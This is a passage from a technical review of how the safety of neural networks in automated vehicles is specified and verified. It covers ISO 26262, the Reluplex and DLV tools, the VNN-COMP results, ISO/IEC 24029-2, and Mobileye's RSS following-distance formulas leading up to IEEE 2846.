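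Salay and Czarnecki also want engineers to examine why each test passed or failed. A network might have learned to rely on the average brightness of an image, if brightness happened to correlate with the presence of pedestrians in the data. It could then pass many tests for a reason that would not hold on the road.

### How many mistakes to accept

Better data can reduce a network's errors but is unlikely to eliminate them. ISO 26262 accepts a very low failure rate in hardware because hardware fails at random. But engineers can always correct a program that gives the wrong output for a known input, so Salay and Czarnecki read the standard as treating every failed test as serious, at every ASIL. This requirement is hard for a neural component to meet because it typically fails some of its tests.

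Spanfelner and colleagues had proposed extending the hardware approach to these errors. Engineers would estimate how often the system will violate a safety goal, state their confidence in that estimate, and compare the estimate with an accepted rate. For example, if a braking system's radar can mistake a drinks can for a car, engineers could calculate how often a can will lie at the critical angle and distance, or run the finished system on a large amount of recorded driving and count the false detections. If the rate were low enough, they would accept the remaining risk and continue to monitor the system after it went on sale.

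This gives a developer something to demonstrate in place of a proof, but the result is only as good as the list of situations engineers thought to include. The approach also needs an agreed limit, which Spanfelner and colleagues hoped carmakers and suppliers would settle together. The comparison with hardware is also imperfect, because an identical spare will probably still work when a chip fails at random, whereas two copies of the same network will make the same mistake on the same image. Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover such insufficiencies, but ISO kept them out of the edition's scope.

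### Designing the car around the network

Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better training data alone could make a network reliable enough for a high ASIL, because the number of possible inputs is too large. They recommended designing the rest of the system to tolerate the network's errors. A car could use several pedestrian detectors, built with different types of model and trained on different data, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This helps only when the detectors make different mistakes.

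Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, favoured a design in which a complex component works out what the car should do and a separate, simpler safety component monitors it. They thought that certifying the complex algorithms remained a significant challenge, but that this design would let engineers apply existing software safety methods.

The simpler component is a runtime checker, which tests a complex component's outputs while the car is driving and overrides unsafe ones. Salay and Czarnecki suggest developing the checker to a high ASIL and having it enforce the partial specification. If the detector violates the specification, the checker switches the function off and brings the system to a safe state. Engineers can formally specify the checker but not the detector. However, the checker can catch only the errors that the partial specification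 covers, so the eight-foot rule removes some false alarms but never catches a missed pedestrian.

In another of their designs, when the detection network's confidence is low, the car falls back on a cautious rule that treats any object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. The car would then also react to dogs and litter bins, which may be tolerable if it happens rarely. The fallback works only if the network's confidence is low when its output is wrong. Salay and Czarnecki warn that one common measure of confidence becomes less reliable for rare inputs, where the fallback would matter most.

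All these designs need a detector that is separate from the rest of the software. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. It may develop parts that seem to detect lanes or plan a path, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them, so an assessor has no stable part to examine. Such a network can also need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. Salay and colleagues therefore advised ISO to allow machine learning only within components. Some carmakers later put end-to-end driving into production.

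### What practitioners wanted

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with engineers from the Swedish vehicle industry, which used a camera that detects animals as an example. The participants asked how ISO 26262 would classify a neural network, what complete test coverage would mean for one, and whether they could treat its misclassifications as hardware failures. Some wanted a formal or semi-formal notation for safety requirements on networks. Defining verifiable low-level requirements seemed to be among the hardest problems.

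The researchers also surveyed 49 practitioners in summer 2017, of whom 20 worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Only ten thought their organisations were well prepared to verify safety-critical machine learning. Robustness, meaning correct behaviour despite bad inputs or difficult conditions, worried them most, and 29 called it extremely important. They considered simulated test cases the most promising remedy and most often rated formal methods "moderately promising". The researchers recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups, and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The survey therefore shows what concerned some safety engineers at the time rather than which methods work.

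Borg and colleagues reviewed 64 papers and found that researchers most often proposed formal methods, control theory or probabilistic methods. None of the proposed solutions addressed how to specify requirements for a learning system. The workshop participants particularly favoured a "safety cage", a monitor that checks the network's input and hands control to conventional software when the input looks unlike the training data. Borg later helped build such a monitor into SMIRK.

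Borg and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would probably require new standards rather than gradual updates to ISO 26262. They knew ISO was preparing one, ISO/PAS 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, but had not yet seen its contents.

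## Proving properties of neural networks, 2016–2026

A computer can prove things about a trained neural network, even though nobody can read the network as a reviewer reads code, because it is a fixed, though very long, formula. In 2016 and 2017, researchers built tools that take a network, a range of inputs and a property, and try to prove that the property holds for every input in the range. Earlier tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 units between the input and the output.

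### A proof about two units

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here is a network with one input and two such units:

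y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and an engineer wants to prove that y is always at least 0.4. Testing a thousand values of x would reveal no failure, but it would leave the values in between unchecked.

The quickest method is to work out the range of each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between 0 and 1.5. This range is too wide to prove that the difference stays above 0.4. Its lower limit combines the value of one unit at x = 0.5 with the value of the other at x = 1.5, but x cannot have both values at once. Abstract interpretation raises false alarms about ordinary programs for the same reason.

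The range can be split at x = 1, where ReLU(x − 1) switches on. Below 1, that unit outputs zero, so y = x, which is at least 0.5. From 1 upwards, both units are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. In both cases y is at least 0.5, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many values of x. If the engineer had asked for y ≥ 0.6, the same split would have produced a counterexample, x = 0.5.

Splitting takes much more computation as units are added, because each one can be on or off. Two units give up to four combinations, ten give up to 1,024, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The example needed only two cases because x is always positive, so ReLU(x) is always on. Practical tools depend on having units like this, which stay on or stay off for every input in the range. A narrower range fixes more units in this way and leaves fewer cases to check.

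### Searching around a single image

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) faced the specification problem in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They wrote that image classifiers "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense", because a classifier should ideally match what a person sees. They therefore asked the narrower question of whether a network gives the same answer for every image close to one that a person has labelled.

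This property is called local robustness. A network F is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if

∀x′ [ ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ → F(x′) = F(x) ]

The distance ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change to any single input, such as the brightness of one pixel. Huang and colleagues measured distance differently, but the idea is the same. The labelled image takes the place of the missing specification.

The tool DLV divided the region around an image into small steps and searched them systematically, analyzing the network layer by layer. On a laptop, DLV took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that a network classified it as a speed limit of 30. It took seconds to alter an 80 sign so that the network classified it as a 30 with 99% confidence.

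Huang and colleagues also tested DLV on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers set during training. For one street sign, DLV found no error when it could change 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the network's second layer. This result covers only 0.6% of the values in that layer, and only changes of the sizes the researchers chose.

A smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how checking in steps can miss an error. They trained a network to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve, and checked nine points spread over a square. The network gave the same answer for all nine, although its answer changed elsewhere in the square. DLV found the change only when it searched more finely at the next layer. Finer steps take longer, and they concluded that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of features and becomes prohibitive for larger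 images.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) sought a guarantee that also covered the inputs between tested points. Their test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It chose manoeuvres using a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes.

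Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property, and proves the property if no such input exists. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear equations and inequalities. ReLUs are not linear, so Reluplex at first allows a unit's output to be wrong for its input. It then corrects these errors one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after correcting it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about 10% of the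 units.

They wrote ten properties, with these results for five of them:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If it is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
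| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that engineers had already noticed in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues also required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks they checked, 35 broke this rule. They later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The specification was therefore wrong, or at least stricter than necessary.

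Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result. They also proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

Katz and colleagues objected that DLV's search over finite steps was reliable only if the steps represented everything between them. Huang and colleagues replied, in a later version of their paper, that the benefit of covering the gaps was not yet clear, and doubted that Reluplex could scale to practical networks. Both had a point, since Reluplex gave the stronger guarantee but for networks of only 300 units. DLV's network for handwritten digits had 21,632 units in its first layer alone.

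### Why an aircraft network can have a specification

The ACAS Xu properties are more like the braking rule than like "detect every pedestrian", because every input is a quantity with a unit. "Straight ahead and approaching" becomes a set of ranges. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the bearing is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, the other aircraft is heading almost directly back, and both speeds are above given limits. An expert can examine and dispute those numbers. The engineers could also compare the networks with the old table.

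A camera network's inputs are pixels, and no set of brightness ranges defines "a pedestrian is ahead". ACAS Xu avoids this problem because other equipment converts the sensor signals into distances and angles first. As with the braking rule, the proof does not cover errors in those measurements. Even with correct inputs, the ten properties cover only the advice the system gives. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that following the advice prevents collisions.

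Local robustness can be specified for both kinds of network, because it requires only an example input and a distance. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for it at five input points. At one point, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 would alter the advice, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. At another, it proved robustness for changes of up to 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05. They also defined a global version, which compares two copies of the network across all inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

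For a pedestrian detector, local robustness is a partial specification with the same weakness as Salay and Czarnecki's invariants. A detector that misses the person in the original image can still be locally robust if it also misses them in every similar image. The proof also covers only the original image and those similar to it.

### Specifying the car instead of the network

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry questioned whether engineers need to specify the neural network itself. They thought that a formal specification for object recognition might be impossible to write, and proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, the requirement that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to formalise and does not mention a neural network.

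*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda also published in 2016, had a similar aim. It called for self-driving cars to be verifiable where possible, and suggested building AI from modules so that engineers could combine guarantees about the parts into guarantees about the whole. Seshia and colleagues were more cautious about combining guarantees, writing that theories for doing so existed for digital circuits and embedded systems but not yet for systems with learned parts.

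A specification for the whole car is easier to write than one for its neural network, but not necessarily easier to prove. The proof needs a model of the car's surroundings as well as of the car. Seshia and colleagues pointed out that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list everything the model should include. A model that allows for any conceivable behaviour is safer but produces so many false alarms that it is useless.

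The proof also has to assume something about perception. To prove that a car keeps its distance, an engineer might assume that the car's software has the correct position of every object within 80 metres. This is much the same requirement that nobody could prove the detector met. Seshia and colleagues proposed choosing assumptions that the car can check while it drives, and acting when one fails. This works for an assumption such as "the road is dry", but it is harder for "the camera has missed nobody", because the car can't detect that the camera missed someone unless another sensor picks that person up.

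### What the tools could do by 2026

Developers of verification tools have competed each year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 30 sets.

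The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its main technique is to bound each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the two-unit example, ReLU(x − 1) is never greater than 0.5x − 0.25 for x between 0.5 and 1.5. Therefore

y ≥ x − (0.5x − 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.25

which is at least 0.5 over the whole range. That proves the property without any splitting. When the lines are too loose, the tool splits units into cases and works on many of them at once on a graphics processor.

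The ACAS Xu networks are still among the problems. The organisers allow 116 seconds for each combination of property and network, whereas Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property. Researchers still build on Reluplex, as in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks, the kind most often used on images.

Networks have not grown as much as one might expect. The largest in the 2026 competition is VGG16, the design that Huang and colleagues examined ten years earlier. The difficulty of a problem depends at least as much on how far the inputs may vary, and for images the variations remain small:

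| Problem set | Input | Changes the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Colour images, 32 × 32 pixels | Up to 1/255 in every colour value |
| Networks trained to be provable | Small colour images | Up to 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 |
| VGG16 | Colour images, 224 × 224 pixels | From a single pixel to the whole image |
| MetaRoom, for indoor robots | Colour images, 32 × 56 pixels | Camera movements of about 0.01 mm, or rotations of 0.00025 degrees |

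A colour value usually has 256 levels, so 1/255 is the smallest possible change. An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and if each can stay the same or move one level up or down, a single proof covers as many as 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, far more than any test could. But all of these images would look the same to a person, and the proof does not cover an image of the same scene taken a second later.

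The 94% also needs care because it is a share of problems that researchers chose for a competition. They often remove the very easy ones and set time limits so that a whole set takes about six hours. Six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained to make proofs easier are a better guide to what a network can achieve. The most accurate one labels 85% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove it both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 on only 60%. For the two networks trained for changes of 8/255, these shares fall to about 57% and 35%. The tool had nearly 17 minutes for each image and ran out of time on 5% of all the images.

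#### Driving perception

Three of the problem sets concern images from a car's camera. One uses networks that recognise German traffic signs, with weights restricted mostly to +1 and −1 to save computing power. Its 45 problems use only three images per network, with five sizes of change to each image. The best network recognises 96% of German signs but 88% of Belgian ones, and proofs about three German images would not reveal this weakness.

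Another set uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. Its developers replaced the main part with a much smaller network to simplify verification, and the images measure 52 × 52 pixels. An image from the camera of SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, has more than 130 times as many pixels. The property to be verified is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. As described, the property sets no limit on how far the box may move, although emergency braking depends on where the pedestrian is.

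The most inventive of the three tries to write a specification for camera images. It trains one network to generate a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and another to estimate the distance from the picture, then joins them into a single network. The combined network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings as its inputs, instead of pixels. An engineer can therefore again write a requirement in physical units, namely that the estimated distance must be close to the requested one. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to fog if the generator never draws a vehicle in fog. The requirement itself is also wrong if the generator draws the vehicle at the wrong distance.

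All these properties are either true or false. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) objects that some unsafe actions are only marginally unsafe while others carry severe risks. This matters for cars because braking slightly late and not braking at all would both count as failures.

#### Can engineers trust the tools?

Verification tools contain bugs, and some competition problems exist only to catch them. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

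Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it. A good competition record is useful evidence, but it isn't the same as tool qualification. The case for proofs that a simple program can check is stronger when an AI has written the tool.

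### ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard for the method

In August 2023 ISO and IEC published a standard on proving robustness, ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. The standard distinguishes between demonstrating robustness, which developers can do with statistics, and proving it, which takes some kind of formal analysis. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42, prepared it with a European committee, CEN/CLC/JTC 21.

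Developers must first define a domain, the set of possible inputs, by clearly defined attributes such as the size of a face in a picture. The standard then covers four properties. The car examples here are illustrations:

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the inputs change | The label "pedestrian" survives camera noise |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when the inputs change | How far an estimated distance shifts as the light fades |
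| Relevance | How the inputs rank by their effect on the output | Whether the pixels showing the person matter more than those showing the sky |
| Reachability | Whether the system can get into certain states in a given environment | Whether a braking controller can reach zero distance while still moving |

Stability is the criterion closest to local robustness. A stability criterion must hold across a whole domain, not just for a set of examples, and the developer must state the domain, the possible outputs and the expected property. It also requires knowing in advance what the output should be. ISO/IEC recommends stability criteria for any decision a network makes, such as a classification, but advises against them for chaotic systems, where a small change in the input should sometimes change the answer.

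A sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause the output to vary, and the developer compares the result with what they expected. A relevance analysis could expose a detector that relies on the average brightness of an image. A reachability analysis needs a model of the environment, which raises again the difficulty that Seshia and colleagues described.

The methods in the standard include solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking. Reluplex is a solver, while working out the range of each unit is a simple form of abstract interpretation. Model checking suits a network that acts repeatedly, because the tool can explore the states that the network's actions lead to. The standard defines model checking as "formal expression of a theory", which doesn't explain the method. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of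 neural networks* (2022), used those words to define "model", so someone seems to have merged the two terms.

Each method can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Analysis of the two-unit network gave a proof that y ≥ 0.4, a counterexample to y ≥ 0.6 and, when it used only the ranges, an inconclusive result. A developer with an inconclusive result can only record the attempt in the safety case, although the result is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

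This third outcome explains how the standard can describe formal methods as "applicable to all types of neural networks" and state in the same sentence that they can have problems with scale. A developer can write down a robustness property for a network of any size and start a tool on it, but the tool may not finish. The competition's vision transformers, for instance, have only two or three layers because their developers shrank them to make verification feasible. For a full-sized driving network, "applicable" may mean little more than that an engineer can specify the property and start the tool.

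ISO/IEC calls it a drawback of local robustness that a guarantee applies only to the chosen sample. Global properties are possible where each input has a meaning, and ISO/IEC gives the example of collision avoidance in air traffic.

The standard mentions self-driving vehicles as an example, but it is a general AI standard, and like ISO's other standards it binds a carmaker only through a contract or regulation. The same is true of ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, a broader specification on verifying and validating AI systems, which treats formal methods as one approach alongside simulation and evaluation.

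## Mathematical rules for safe driving, 2017–2026

In 2017, Mobileye, which makes camera systems for cars and was then an Intel subsidiary, published formulas that specify the behaviour of the whole car instead of its neural network. Seshia and colleagues had suggested this approach a year earlier. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls the formulas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS refers only to positions, speeds and accelerations, so it applies whether a neural network or ordinary code decides what the car does.

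Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors turned to formulas because test driving can prove little about safety. They estimated a human driver's risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour, and wanted automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take at least a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. Even then, a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without one.

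### A formula for following distance

The first RSS rule is not to hit anyone from behind. If the car in front brakes suddenly, the car behind must be able to stop in time. The smallest safe gap is

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the cars | To be calculated |
| v | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
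| u | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time before the rear car brakes | 1 s |
| a | Hardest the rear car may accelerate during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least braking the rear car will then achieve | 4 m/s² |
| c | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates throughout the response time, so it starts to brake at 32 m/s:

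d = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 m

If the engineers instead assume that the rear car will always brake at 8 m/s² or more, the third term halves to 64 and the safe gap falls to 38.75 m. The two-second rule taught to human drivers gives 60 m at this speed, which lies between the two results.

Both calculations are correct, and the same proof covers both. But if the engineers assume the car can brake at 8 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car follows 64 m too closely and may crash while obeying the formula. The safety claim therefore depends on the values of b and c, which can't be derived mathematically.

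The value of c is especially hard to choose because the rear car can't know how good the front car's brakes are. A very high value is safer, but it makes the rear car treat everything ahead as stationary, which would require a gap of 159 m in the first example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought this would prevent normal traffic flow. They wanted regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

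### What RSS proves

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at a rate of at most *a* during the response time. It must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car must not start moving while the gap is unsafe.

The proof works by induction over time. If the gap is safe at the start, no collision can happen while it stays safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision, because d was calculated for that manoeuvre. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument covers each later dangerous situation in the journey. A car that follows the rule will therefore never hit the car in front, provided the front car does not brake harder than c or roll backwards.

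The other four rules require the car not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on its right of way, to be cautious where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. A second formula gives the safe sideways distance. On an ordinary multi-lane road, a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too small. The car can check each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit, so ten vehicles need only ten checks.

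Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no collisions can occur if all road users follow the rules. A single car that follows them can still be hit, for example on a busy motorway, where a car with vehicles on every side cannot stop one of them from driving into it. In mixed traffic, RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will not *cause* a crash. Under RSS, the responsible party is whoever failed to respond properly.

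RSS requires further assumptions about hidden road users. A child might be standing behind any parked car, so RSS includes an assumed maximum speed at which the child could run out. Without this limit, the car would have to drive very slowly past every parked vehicle, but the safety guarantee does not cover a child who runs faster than the limit.

The proof also assumes correct perception, because the formula takes the gap and the speeds as inputs. As with the braking rule, the proof does not cover errors in those measurements. If the car fails to detect a vehicle, it never applies the formula to that vehicle.

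Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that sensing mistakes can still cause accidents, and set a target of no more than one such accident per billion hours. They propose three separate sensing subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and reports a false one with probability at most p, the probability that the vote is wrong is at most

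6kp²

Here k accounts for subsystems that fail together more often than chance would predict. If p is one in 100,000 and k is 1, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the target. Each subsystem would then need on the order of 100,000 hours of test driving instead of a billion.

The weak point is k. If two subsystems fail together 100 times as often as chance predicts, the limit rises to 60 times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that k should be small because the sensors have different weaknesses. For example, bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. This is plausible, but testing each subsystem separately cannot confirm it, because that doesn't measure how often two fail at once. RSS therefore replaces the statistical argument about planning with a proof, but still needs a statistical argument about perception.

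A later variant includes the uncertainty in the calculation. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes how the perception system's confidence can provide a lower bound on the probability that an action is safe. For example, if the system is 99% confident that the gap is between 45 and 55 m, the car can plan for 45 m. This helps only if the stated confidence is accurate, and Salay and Czarnecki had warned that it may not be for rare inputs.

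### Objections and Mobileye's replies

EE Times reported that when RSS appeared, some observers objected that it was a model for assigning blame rather than a model of safety. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua (2017), replied that its purpose was not to protect manufacturers from liability. Under RSS, a car with a green light must not hit a vehicle blocking the junction, and a car may cross a solid line to escape a collision.

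Shashua challenged critics to find an accident for which RSS assigns blame differently from common sense. Mobileye had examined 37 scenarios that cover 99.4% of about 6 million American crashes, and all 37 fitted the model. This is evidence that RSS can describe most crashes, but it doesn't show how many of them a car using RSS would have avoided.

The RSS paper describes a crash with no clear culprit. A car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind hits the stationary vehicle. The first car broke the rules but was not in the crash, and the driver behind was entitled to assume that the first car was keeping a safe distance from anything ahead.

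Missy Cummings of Duke University told EE Times that a mathematical proof of safety is not what test engineers mean by proving safety. She also doubted that software faults would be as rare as Mobileye hoped, given the history of recalls. This doubt was largely consistent with the RSS paper, which excludes hardware failures, software faults and sensing mistakes from its proof. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University welcomed RSS as a start but expected some of its assumptions to fail on real roads.

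Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) later examined those assumptions in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a paper from a project that Intel funded, with an Intel employee as a co-author. They confirmed the following-distance formula for common situations but found that it can miss a collision that happens during braking.

The safe-distance formula can give too small a gap when the rear vehicle brakes harder than the one in front. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 9 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, ignoring response time. A lorry ahead of it travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at only 4 m/s² also needs 50 m, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the car gains 10 m on the lorry in the two seconds of braking before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of at least 10 m. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear vehicle brakes less hard than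 the front one. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula to cover it.

Their main concern was the range of possible values. With both cars at 25 m/s and a response time of half a second, they calculated these gaps:

| Least braking of the rear car | Hardest braking of the front car | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g, as on ice | 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m |

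A gap long enough to be safe on ice would be far too long on a dry road. A car may not know its own braking ability, contrary to Shashua's statement that machines always do, because hot brakes, worn tyres or a puddle can reduce it. Some events violate almost any assumption, such as a boulder that stops the front car dead or a lorry that spills its load across the road.

Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as a fairly flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph. Each region would have its own limits and its own proof, and the car would switch between them as conditions changed. The uncertainty then lies in whether the car has chosen the right region. If it doesn't notice a patch of ice, for example, the proof it is relying on may not apply.

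Another worry was that leaving cautious gaps between cars would slow traffic. In *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye proposed a version of RSS that brakes on behalf of human drivers, and argued that it would not reduce traffic flow. The guarantee again holds only if everyone complies. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the choice of parameters as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". This is a fair description, but it means two countries could choose different values and both call their cars provably safe.

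### From RSS to IEEE 2846

In 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) approved a project to develop a standard for how automated vehicles make decisions. Jack Weast of Intel, one of Koopman's co-authors, chaired the working group, and Intel offered RSS as the starting point. According to the announcement in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making*, the standard would include a "formal rules-based mathematical model", along with a test method and tools for checking whether a vehicle conformed. IEEE hoped to publish a first draft within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*.

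The standard that IEEE published in April 2022, IEEE 2846, prescribes no such model and no formula. It requires developers to consider a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users may reasonably be expected to do. The assumptions apply to particular scenarios, such as following another vehicle, meeting a pedestrian on a crossing or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For following another vehicle, the assumption is

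β(t) ≤ β_max

One assumption is that the braking β of the vehicle in front never exceeds a maximum, which is the quantity c in the RSS formula. The assumption does not give a value for c or include the rest of the formula. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the assumptions include limits on walking speed and response time.

According to slides from the working group, IEEE (2022), a developer may use these assumptions in an equation, a set of more general rules or a list of behaviours for each scenario. The optional part of the standard has seven kinds of method for checking that a developer has considered these assumptions, including formal methods, simulation and road testing, but there are no pass or fail criteria. According to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system.

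IEEE thus kept the assumptions behind RSS but dropped the requirement for a proof. This was less ambitious than Intel's announcement, but it let companies with other safety models use the standard. By 2023, employees of Uber, Waymo and Zoox led the working group, according to IEEE (2023). An older Chinese industry standard stayed closer to Mobileye's model. The China ITS Industry Alliance based this 2019 standard on RSS, including the minimum safe distance and the proper response, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*.

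In the IEEE SA interview *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, Weast said that regulators should choose the numbers for IEEE 2846, just as they choose speed limits. The 2022 slides list only two regulatory precedents, one from the UN and one from Germany. The German rule allows developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² in the first RSS example increases the safe gap from 102.75 m to 114 m.

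The choice is less obvious for other quantities. IEEE calls behaviour reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". In the working group's review of published measurements, pedestrian speeds range from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A car that assumed every pedestrian on the pavement might run at that maximum would hardly be able to move.

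*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) took limits for four scenarios from recorded traffic. IEEE SA then published guidance on choosing and validating such values in its *IEEE Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024). According to IEEE SA, a 2025 amendment to IEEE 2846 added lane changes and more types of road user.

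Engineers now use the standard as one part of a larger safety argument. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat it as the source of assumptions about other road users and leave malfunctions to ISO 26262. Three of the six people who wrote the paper are from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

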